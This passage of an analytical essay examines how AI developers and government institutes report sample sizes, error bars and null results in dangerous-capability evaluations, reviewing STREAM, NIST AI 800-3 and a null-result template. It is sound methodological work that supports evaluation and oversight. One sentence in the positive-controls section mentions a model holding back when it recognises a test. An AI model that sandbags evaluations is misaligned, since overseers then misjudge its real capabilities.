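CAISI keeps several test sets private, including its malicious cyber requests and its sensitive biology questions. Those sets measure whether a model refuses, not whether its answers are correct, so they provide no biology capability score. CAISI also keeps PortBench, a software test, private so that models can't train on it. Its main cyber benchmarks are public, so outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

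AISI describes the skills and difficulty levels in its narrow suite, but its results posts don't list the tasks or the number of successes on each. Publishing the tasks could help attackers or let developers train models on them. AISI could avoid both risks by giving each task an anonymous label and publishing only its number of successes. METR does much the same for a suite in which most tasks are private.

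| What a reader needs | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 96 narrow tasks, with a breakdown by level for a subset of 70; ranges reported one at a time | Given for CTF-Archive (285) and ExploitBench (41); missing from the Kimi K2 Thinking table |
| Attempts per task | 5 or 10 on narrow tasks; usually 10 to 12 on ranges, with 5 at the highest budget for some models | Usually not stated; 1 fits CTF-Archive and 3 fits ExploitBench |
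| Outcomes per task | Takeovers for each range; mostly averages by level for narrow tasks | No, but a chart counts the flaws at which models reached each exploit milestone |
| Resampling unit | Tasks and attempts for time horizons; ranges show only the worst and best attempts | Not stated; the ExploitBench errors fit single flags |
| How tasks are related | Steps in each range form a chain; not stated for narrow tasks | All ExploitBench flaws are in V8; all CTF-Archive challenges come from one platform |

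## Outside reviews of company reports and the STREAM standard

Outside readers began to review these publications more systematically in 2025. That spring, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). The main objection is that the companies don't explain why their results show that a model is safe, but some of the objections are about sample size and others depend on it.

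### Scores without an argument

In biology, o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four tests. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and it didn't explain what results would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, but it didn't say how many they would need to solve. Its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them. Better error bars would not fix these problems, because readers would still have no stated threshold to compare the results with.

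Anthropic's cyber argument for Claude Opus 4 also rests on very few tasks. The company called its network challenges "key indicators for catastrophic risk" and reported that the model solved the only easy challenge and one of the three medium ones. One success in three is compatible with any true success rate from about 1% to 91%.

In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic ran only four trials of one task with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the results varied widely between trials. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the mean of four trials extends about 1.6 standard deviations to each side, compared with 0.5 for 20 trials. The true standard deviation could also be nearly four times the estimate. The complaint is fair, but it concerns precision on a single task, and running 20 trials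 of that task instead of four would hardly strengthen a claim about AI research in general.

Anthropic gives larger counts for other tests in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, so readers can check what those tests support. It used one of them to rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and the threshold was success in 20% of trials. It succeeded in 4 of 30 (13%), which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 31%, and a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would have 4 or fewer successes about 26% of the time. Even for this one task, readers can't tell from the trials whether the model's true rate is above or below the threshold.

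Another conclusion in the card depends on what a ± sign means. Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with and without the model. External participants' average scores were 24% ± 9% without it and 50% ± 21% with it, and Anthropic employees' were 27% ± 9% and 57% ± 20%. The company calculated an improvement of about 2.1 times, less than the 2.8 times it considered an acceptable risk. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the combined results are compatible with an improvement of about 1.4 to 3.0 times, a range that includes 2.8. If they are standard deviations between participants, the interval depends on the number of participants, which the text doesn't give.

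### One attempt or ten

The argument over pass@1 and pass@10 concerns the 42 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should take an engineer more than an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 of them over 20 attempts at each, or 193 successes out of 840 (23%). As a pass@1 result, this is well below Anthropic's threshold of 50%. Even if every attempt at a given task had the same outcome, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 36%.

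Stein-Perlman objects to the metric. Anthropic had previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries (pass@10), because it expected a success rate of 10% could easily be raised much higher. Under that rule, the same model could have scored anywhere from 23%, if it always solved the same tasks, to 93%, if it had the same success rate on every task, so it might have crossed a 50% threshold. Results for each task would show whether it did, and Anthropic could have calculated pass@10 from the 20 attempts it already had.

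For an argument that a capability is absent, pass@10 seems more useful than pass@1 because it gives some warning of what the model might do after modest improvements. That warning is far from certain, since a model with a 10% success rate on a task will fail all ten tries 35% of the time. There is also a reasonable case for pass@1. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "reliably" do most such tasks, and a model that succeeds once in ten tries isn't reliable. OpenAI also used pass@1 for o3 on this benchmark, since an engineer couldn't tell which attempt would pass. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees about the metric, and admits being unable to make that person's case convincingly.

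Pass@10 also doesn't make up for having too few tasks. In an early Anthropic test of autonomy, a model reached the warning line if it passed at least half of five tasks, with ten tries at each. A model able to pass 60% of such tasks would still fall short about a third of the time, because three or more of the five would happen to be tasks it couldn't do.

Stein-Perlman gives an example of how much the scoring rule can change a result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic's cyber results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet combine different scoring rules in one total. The model solved 4 of 13 medium challenges at "between pass@5 and pass@30". A challenge that the model solves on 5% of attempts would count as solved 23% of the time with five attempts and 79% with 30, so the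 total depends on which challenges got the extra attempts.

Other errors come from how well the tester set up the model, which Stein-Perlman calls elicitation. On four research engineering tasks from RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an earlier Claude model and 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had measured 0.51 for the earlier model on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for that model differ by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, and repeating either test would not reveal this gap. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. Part of the gap may also come from how METR combined attempts, which Stein-Perlman had not investigated.

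### Replies to the criticism

Readers who commented on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* drew different conclusions. One thought the criticism circular, since someone has to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little use in practice. That is a serious argument, but the companies would have to make it in their reports, and it would imply that the tests provide little evidence either way. A third, replying to another copy of the post, doubted that companies would ever volunteer unfavourable results. Stein-Perlman, when asked what difference it all made, admitted not knowing and didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much.

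The companies soon changed their position on biology. By August 2025, as Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now relied on safeguards against misuse and theft. This largely answered the complaint that their biology scores didn't show safety, because they no longer claimed the scores did. The complaint still applies wherever a company argues that a model is below a threshold.

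### What STREAM requires

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) turns complaints like these into a checklist. Tegan McCaslin, Luca Righetti and six co-authors published the first version in August 2025. They built on an earlier checklist by Righetti and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They had five people use a late draft to grade two recent reports, to see whether its wording led to similar grades.

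The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance (usually that of human experts), and interpretation of the results. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a stricter one. Three of the criteria relate most directly to sample size.

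| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2(i) Number of items | How many different items the model faced | If these came from a longer test, its length and how the tester chose them |
| 4(i) Summary statistics | A suitable statistic, such as the mean or maximum | The number in print, with a reason for the choice |
| 4(ii) Uncertainty | An interval with its confidence level, or another measure such as a standard error | The number of runs, and the uncertainty measure in print |

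STREAM applies only to benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It offers some early advice on trials with human participants, such as Anthropic's planning exercise, but no criteria for them. It assesses only how well a test is reported, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

STREAM requires all the information to be in a single document. This helps readers, who would otherwise have to search older publications for essential facts. If the rule applied to cyber tests, Anthropic's September 2026 card would get no credit for the company's April disclosure that nearly all of an earlier model's Firefox exploits relied on two bugs.

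Some details of the standard are less helpful. When a test gives the model a long task, STREAM asks for the number of subtasks or another indication of size. A developer could satisfy that with a figure like the 8,316 gradable items in PaperBench, which come from only 20 papers. STREAM also lets developers omit the number of runs when they report a best-of-N score, on the assumption that N already gives it. But N can differ from the number of runs, as in OpenAI's pass@12 for o3, which came from 16 attempts per challenge. A maximum score also tends to rise with the number of runs, but a developer can omit that number and still get half credit for its uncertainty measure.

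### Full credit without the missing facts

Of the five facts a reader needs, STREAM requires the number of tasks and, for full credit, the number of runs. It doesn't require the outcomes per task, the resampling unit or an explanation of how the tasks are related. It encourages a plot of the full distribution of performance, which could provide some of the missing information, but a developer can get full credit without one.

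A reported interval can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, and the STREAM standard's own sample answers may include an example. In one, a fictional model scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten complete runs of the test. Another gives the same mean and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, ten runs have a standard error of 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points, and a 95% interval of ±5.1 points. The reported interval is ±5.2 points, which is consistent with variation between runs alone. It would then apply only to that fixed set of questions.

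The results in the second example fit a test of 32 questions. The best run scored 68.8%, and 22 out of 32 is 68.75%. That run answered seven more questions correctly than the average run, so the average would be about 15. Multiplying the variance between runs by 32 gives an average p(1 − p) of about 0.215 for single questions. The total variance is 0.473 × 0.527, or 0.249, so ρ is 1 − 0.215/0.249, or about 0.14. For a claim about similar questions, the interval should then be about ±8.2 points instead of ±5.2.

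A ρ of 0.14 is very low compared with the values researchers have measured on real tests. With the invented suite's 0.71, ten runs of 32 questions would give ±2.9 points if only the attempts varied and ±14.9 if the questions varied too. The difference could matter, because in another of STREAM's examples any score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. The whole interval around 47.3% is below that line with ±2.9 or ±5.2, but it extends to 62% with ±14.9. A developer could earn full credit under 4(ii) by reporting the narrowest of the three intervals.

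This can happen in practice. CAISI published standard errors for ExploitBench that seem to treat each step of an exploit as an independent observation. STREAM doesn't cover cyber tests, but by the same criteria CAISI would get full credit for stating the number of flaws and half credit for uncertainty. It would lose the other half only because it didn't state the number of attempts. STREAM lets testers choose their uncertainty measure. They could tell readers which one they chose by adding a short phrase, such as "resampling questions", after each interval.

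### Three reports compared with the standard

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of them graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons, and all three met to settle disagreements. Only one person did the initial grading for Gemini. They sent the grades to the companies and considered objections before finalising the grades.

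Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. The total is 23 instead of 28 apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. The average report looks much worse than this combined score, which takes the best result for each criterion from any test in any report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

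None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They didn't include example questions from their biology and chemistry tests or fully explain how the testers had elicited the model's abilities. They also didn't specify what results would have led to a different conclusion, which was Stein-Perlman's main complaint.

STREAM gives Google DeepMind credit for the labelled intervals on its virology test, which the other two reports lacked, but it has no criterion for explaining what a bootstrap resampled, as OpenAI did in the o3 card. A report can therefore get a better grade on this point while explaining less about what its error bars mean.

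The virology test also shows that a tie between two models can hide a real difference. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers used the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. If so, adding questions or attempts would have made the misleading tie look more certain.

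Reed and colleagues recommended grading later reports in the same way, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the 2026 reports. Two of them have mixed results on the sample-size criteria. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card gives no question count for the virology test, so it fails 2(i). Its chart has labelled 95% intervals but no number of trials, which earns half credit under 4(ii). OpenAI's GPT-6 card gives the number of ProtocolQA questions, so it meets 2(i). The text gives no interval for the score, so the card could get at most half credit for uncertainty, and only if the chart has suitable error bars. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, which may be true overall, but OpenAI has dropped its account of its confidence intervals since o3.

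The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a broader outside review of disclosure. It records which tests companies describe and what they disclose about their methods. One entry lists 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, along with the test environment, baselines and metrics. Such a record helps readers find the tests, but it doesn't include the number of attempts or the meaning of the error bars.

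In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined whether readers could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only what the company released with each claim. Readers could directly verify 13 of the claims (21%). The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the method and lack of access to the test. Claims in the same document probably share some of these faults, so the 61 claims provide less evidence than 61 independent claims would. Even so, the result suggests that the gaps extend well beyond the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded.

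### Secrecy and attestation

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A full description of a biology test could help someone make a weapon, and published questions can end up in training data, which makes later scores unreliable. Some elicitation methods are also commercially valuable or useful to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations proposes preliminary reporting tiers.

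STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details in two ways. They can redact the dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single example is much less likely to contaminate a test than publishing all of it. Developers can also share details that are too sensitive to print with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and say so in the report. If that party then publicly attests to the information, STREAM doesn't penalise the omission.

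These concerns hardly apply to sample sizes. An attacker gains nothing useful from learning that a test had 108 questions, that the model tried each one three times or that the error bar came from resampling questions. Outcomes per task need slightly more care, because if Anthropic named the one pathogen for which Mythos 5.1 passed the DNA screening test, it could point an attacker towards the model's most dangerous ability. Anonymous task labels would solve this for most tests, including AISI's hacking tasks. A tester could reveal even less by publishing only how many tasks the model never passed, passed once, passed twice and so on, which would still be enough to calculate ρ.

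Attestation works well when readers only need to know that a claim is true, such as that the testers used their best elicitation methods. It is a weaker substitute for numbers, because readers can't recalculate an interval from an expert's approval of it. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic has the same limitation. An attester with access to the private results could do better by publishing a few figures of its own, including the effective sample size and an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks.

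## Statistical proposals for reporting scores and null results

STREAM lets developers choose their own measure of uncertainty, so a report can earn full credit with an interval that covers only one fixed set of questions. Other publications propose specific calculations. Much of the current advice on test scores comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Miller wrote at Anthropic in November 2024. NIST published a framework in February 2026 that separates two meanings of a score. In July 2026, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs published a template for null results.

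### Standard errors and question counts

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions, which is the task-population reading. The standard error takes three steps to calculate:

1. Average the model's answers to each question, so that each question has one score.
2. Find the variance of those n scores.
3. Divide the variance by n and take the square root.

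Each question counts once, however many times the model answered it, so the standard error accounts for both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. Miller suggests printing it in parentheses under every score, next to the number of questions.

Questions that share a passage or a source need an extra term. Miller calls such groups clusters, and adjusts the standard error like this:

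SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over pairs of questions in the same cluster

Here sᵢ is the score on one question, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts twice. The sum is large when a model does well throughout some clusters and badly throughout others. On MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions thus gave only as much precision as about 700 unrelated ones, and ρ within a cluster was about 0.28. Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters, which gives readers the fifth of the five facts, how the tasks are related.

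Miller found that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow, because Meta ignored that several questions share a passage. Miller also found that some other intervals are too wide, because Meta applied a formula for pass-or-fail scores to scores with partial credit.

Miller's suggested tables have no column for attempts per question. This doesn't matter for a claim about how the model would score on similar questions, since the standard error already includes the variation between attempts. But the tables don't show how reliably the model solves any one task.

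Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to get steadier scores. In a true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero removes all variation between attempts at the same question but triples the variation between questions. If the model used to answer a question correctly 60% of the time, it now always gets it right, and if it used to answer correctly 40% of the time, it now always gets it wrong. The score would be the same every time, but it would be a less precise measure of the model's underlying skill than the average of many answers at the original temperature.

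Miller also recommends calculating, before the test, the smallest difference between two models that it could reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. σ² is the average variance between one model's attempts at the same question, and K is the number of attempts. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions.

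Dangerous-capability suites are usually far smaller. If two models both had the variances of the invented suite, and their success rates on its 40 tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable difference would be about 18 percentage points with ten attempts per task and 23 with one. OpenAI's research debugging test and ExploitBench each have 41 tasks, so a ten-point improvement from one model to the next could go undetected on suites like these. Developers could report the smallest detectable difference beside every statement that a model showed no significant improvement.

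Anthropic has been slow to adopt the advice it published in Miller's paper. Its card for Mythos 5.1 came out nearly two years later and still doesn't give the number of questions in the virology test.

### The objection about small suites

Miller's interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 test results with between 3 and 100 questions, using true success rates they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The simple bootstrap also did badly.

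The failure is most obvious when a model gets every question wrong, because the interval then has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which remains reasonable near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval whose prior makes every success rate equally likely. The table applies four methods to two of AISI's results on The Last Ones: three takeovers in ten attempts by the April version of Mythos Preview, and none in ten by Claude Opus 4.6.

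| Method | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 0% to 27.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 6.7% to 65.2% | 0% to 30.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. This is tolerable in an argument that a model is safe, because the upper end of the interval matters most and the exact method puts it too high rather than too low.

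Bowyer and colleagues also tested Miller's adjustment for clusters. With little data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. Intervals based on the simple and clustered standard errors did so too rarely. In the Bayesian model, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ, and a parameter d controls how close together the rates are. In the terms used here, ρ = 1/(1 + d). The model needs priors for both θ and d, and their prior for d puts the median ρ at about 0.59.

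Their objection is correct, and the remedy takes a few lines of code. For a suite of 40 or more tasks and a score well away from 0% or 100%, though, the correction is minor, because an interval that is right 92.5% of the time instead of 95% is only slightly too narrow. Resampling attempts when the claim is about similar tasks causes a larger error, making the interval on the invented suite too narrow by a factor of five. The Wilson formula wouldn't fix this, because it also assumes that every observation is independent.

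### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues (NIST AI 800-3) address that larger error by asking evaluators to specify what they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy corresponds to the fixed-suite reading, and generalized accuracy to the task-population reading. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains why the two need different formulas. The usual standard error over questions is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the variation between questions, which can't affect a score on a fixed set.

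In the invented suite, one attempt at each of the 40 tasks gives 30% ± 14.2 points by the usual formula. That interval is correct for tasks of this kind in general. For these 40 tasks alone, the correct interval would be ± 7.6 points, but a tester with one attempt per task couldn't calculate it, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from a hard task or an unlucky attempt. With ten attempts per task, the tester can calculate both intervals, which are ± 12.2 points for tasks of this kind and ± 2.4 points for these 40.

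NIST points out that one model may be significantly better than another on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. A claim that a new model "significantly" beats an old one is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of accuracy.

#### What the mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest form uses the same capability-minus-difficulty formula as CAISI's combined scores and, like HiBayES, estimates how much difficulty varies between questions. From the same results, a tester can estimate each model's capability and each question's difficulty, and can split the variance into between-question and within-question parts, which a reader needs to calculate ρ.

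The method was tested on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). When the statistical model suited the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, and its intervals were narrower.

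The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the distribution of difficulties. NIST acknowledges this and notes that the method offers some ways to check them. Dangerous-capability suites could be a difficult case because they are small, and a model may always solve some tasks and never solve most of the others, which leaves little data for estimating the difficulty of the unsolved ones. The formula also fits CAISI's two hacking benchmarks poorly. For a single score, the simple standard error over tasks is probably the safer choice.

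Dividing the variance is still useful because it shows differences between sets of questions that average scores don't. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, and the questions differed more from one another. This makes ρ higher for the table questions, so repeat attempts on them add less information.

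The difficulty that question writers assigned to GPQA-Diamond questions was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. If the same is true of hacking tasks, a suite's "expert" tasks may not be the ones a model is most likely to fail.

NIST asks evaluators to choose a statistical model openly and disclose the assumptions, but it doesn't prescribe one formula. In practice, this would add a sentence or two to each chart. CAISI, NIST's own centre, helped to produce the publication in February but hasn't fully followed this advice. Its July report on GLM-5.2 gave standard errors without specifying which accuracy they applied to.

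Related work already uses mixed models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one with a separate baseline for each prompt because it ran the same prompts under several conditions.

### A template for null results

Kaur starts from a question about belief: how far should a clean result move a reader who is unsure whether a model is dangerous? Suppose a dangerous model would produce a harmful answer on a fraction p_u of attempts, and an acceptable one on a smaller fraction p_s. After n independent attempts with no harmful answers, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

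((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and a tenfold cut would take 4,602 prompts. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones, and that a developer can calculate in advance which case applies.

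Kaur writes about harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies to capability tests if solved tasks replace harmful answers. The change in odds depends heavily on ρ. If a model fails all 400 attempts on the invented suite, the odds of a 1% success rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of 7.5 when the attempts are independent, and by a factor of 1.2 when every attempt at a task has the same result.

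The template has 22 rows, which a developer would fill in once for each model and category of harm. The most important ones for sample size are:

- the trial unit, such as a prompt or a whole red-teaming campaign
- the exact number of trials and of harmful results, counted in the same unit
- the number of answers the model generated per prompt
- ρ and the effective sample size
- an exact upper bound that treats trials as independent, and another that allows for clustering
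- how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the capability

#### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur's worked example comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and judged its response to four of them more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur argues that readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters in deployment because users receive responses.

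If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses. Under the same assumption, the rate per prompt is a pass@5 score, which is more relevant for an attacker willing to ask five times. Both rates are useful, and Anthropic could have provided both by reporting one more count.

The example also shows that the template is ambiguous about n. Kaur calculates effective sample size as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), and the template defines m as the number of answers per prompt, so the formula works only if n counts answers. With a ρ of 0.71, the 1,640 responses have an effective sample size of about 427. A developer who had chosen prompts as the trial unit might enter 328 for n and get 85, which is impossible, since 328 unrelated prompts can't have an effective sample size below 328. The template also has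 only one row for ρ, although prompts written from the same prompt template can be correlated too.

#### The audit of nine disclosures

Kaur looked for these facts in nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from the GPT-4 technical report of 2023 to the Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025. Only one result included an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful answers. It must be the Claude 2 result, since the Claude 2 card is among the nine. None of the documents included the information about dependence needed to interpret such a rate.

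Kaur calls the audit preliminary and doesn't publish the findings for each document, so outsiders can't check the coding. The audit covers rates of harmful answers, not capability scores, and includes no documents from 2026. Exact counts have since become easier to find in capability results, such as Anthropic's for ExploitBench and AISI's for network takeovers. The finding about dependence still holds for most of the 2026 cards, which rarely report outcomes for each task.

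#### Positive controls

A score of zero can mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the test couldn't have detected it, for example because the software was faulty, the time limit was too short or the task was impossible. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can use a *positive control*, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and reporting how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish their success rates.

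How much a failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is dangerous depends on the procedure's success rate against acceptable models as well as its success rate on the control. Kaur compares two hypothetical red-teaming procedures that both succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time. The first succeeds against an acceptable model 10% of the time, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. The second succeeds against an acceptable model 85% of the time, so even five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of less than eight.

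For some published null results, other models' successes on the same test already serve as a control, though they aren't labeled as one. Kimi K3 scored zero on ExploitBench, but a broken test is an unlikely explanation because other models succeeded on many of the flaws in the same assessment. GPT-6 Astra's takeovers of AISI's Zero Energy network likewise show that the task GPT-5.6 Sol failed there was possible.

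Astra also illustrates the main difficulty, which is that a developer testing the most capable model yet built may have no stronger model to use as a control. A null result matters most in this case. Human experts can replace the control on some tasks, but at much greater cost. Kaur raises the further problem that a model may hold back when it recognises a test, in which case a control that doesn't hold back would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

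#### Filling in ρ when nothing succeeded

In one row of the template, Kaur asks for ρ "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but a run with no successes contains no information about ρ. The developer can always enter 1, the highest possible value, which gives a bound of 7.2% for the invented null result, but any lower value has to be based on evidence from outside the run.

A positive control is a natural source for ρ. If the original model from the invented suite, which scored 30% with a ρ of 0.71, is the control for a new model that fails all 400 attempts, a beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 3.8% for the new model. The beta-binomial model assumes that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution. Kaur warns against the shortcut of putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, and the warning is justified here because an effective sample size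 of 54 would give a bound of 5.4%.

Borrowing ρ is risky because it differs between models. The counts that Muralidharan and colleagues published for EpiBench, their benchmark of gene-regulation analysis, give values of ρ from 0.47 to 0.82 across 16 systems that attempted the same 106 tasks. Over that range, the bound for the invented null result runs from 2.4% to 4.7%. This is much narrower than the range of 0.75% to 7.2% without any information about ρ, although the ρ of a model that never succeeds might fall outside the EpiBench range.

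| Row | Entry for the invented null result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | One fresh attempt at one task | Test design |
| Trials and successes | 400 and 0 | The run |
| Attempts per task | 10, at each of 40 tasks | The run |
| ρ | 0.71 (range 0.47 to 0.82) | Control model (range from EpiBench) |
| Effective sample size | 54 (range 48 to 76) | Calculated from ρ |
| Exact upper bound | 0.75% | The run |
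| Bound allowing for clustering | 3.8% (range 2.4% to 4.7%) | The run and the borrowed ρ |
| Success rate of the control | 30% | A run with the control model |

The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues always produces an answer, but for a null result the value of ρ comes from the prior. With their prior, the bound for the invented null result is about 4%. If the prior for d had an average of 10 instead of 1, which would make tasks more alike, the same data would give a bound of about 2.5%. A report that uses this method on a null result should therefore state the prior.

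For the bound that allows for clustering, Kaur accepts either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a method that corrects the standard error without modelling how clusters differ. The beta-binomial model looks like the better choice. Estimating equations can give biased estimates and unreliable intervals when clusters differ widely, according to *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity*, a study of rare medical events such as complications of anaesthesia. The study also distinguishes the rate in a typical cluster from the average over all clusters. These can be far apart when events are rare. In a mixed model where a typical task has a success rate of 2% and difficulty varies widely (a standard deviation of 3 on the log-odds scale), the average success rate is about 13%. A developer could report either number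 as "the success rate", and the 2% figure would be much more reassuring.

In medical research, *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* recommends reporting an interval even when a treatment group has no events, and cautions that in small samples the interval depends on the method. Evaluators can report a null result this way in one line. For example, *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, reports that the system refused 0 of 288 legitimate research plans, with a 95% upper bound of 1.03%. It describes the bound as "conditional on treating the plans as independent", so readers who doubt that assumption know not to rely on the bound.

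### What the extra numbers cost

Most of these figures can be reported without new experiments. Muralidharan and colleagues made the EpiBench calculation possible by adding three columns of counts to their results table.

Benchek and colleagues went further with their accounting benchmark, plotting both pass@k and pass^k (the average chance that k attempts all succeed) for every k from 1 to 8. Pass^2 is the average of p², which readers need to calculate ρ and would otherwise have to work out from pass@1 and pass@2. It is hard to read pass^2 precisely from a chart when scores are low, and a table of the eight values would take up less space than the chart.

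Statistical models can reduce the number of attempts these curves require. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to five attempts per task and reports that the results track those from 80 attempts. A mixture is more flexible than the single beta distribution that Singh and Singh found to be badly wrong on one set of mathematics problems, but it still must extrapolate when k is larger than the number of attempts.

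Developers already hold the data for the template's counts and exact bound. Kaur maintains that they hold all the data the template requires, but the positive control and the rows on how results change with reworded prompts or unfamiliar attacks would need separate runs. For the invented suite, a control would add another 400 attempts, unless a stronger model had already attempted the same tasks.

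## What official guidance and evaluators' codes require

None of the main laws and codes on advanced AI requires developers to publish the five facts that readers need. The EU's code of practice mentions sample size and statistical power only as examples of good practice, and California's SB 53 has no statistical requirements. Government institutes give the most specific official advice on error bars, but following it is voluntary.

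### The EU's Code of Practice

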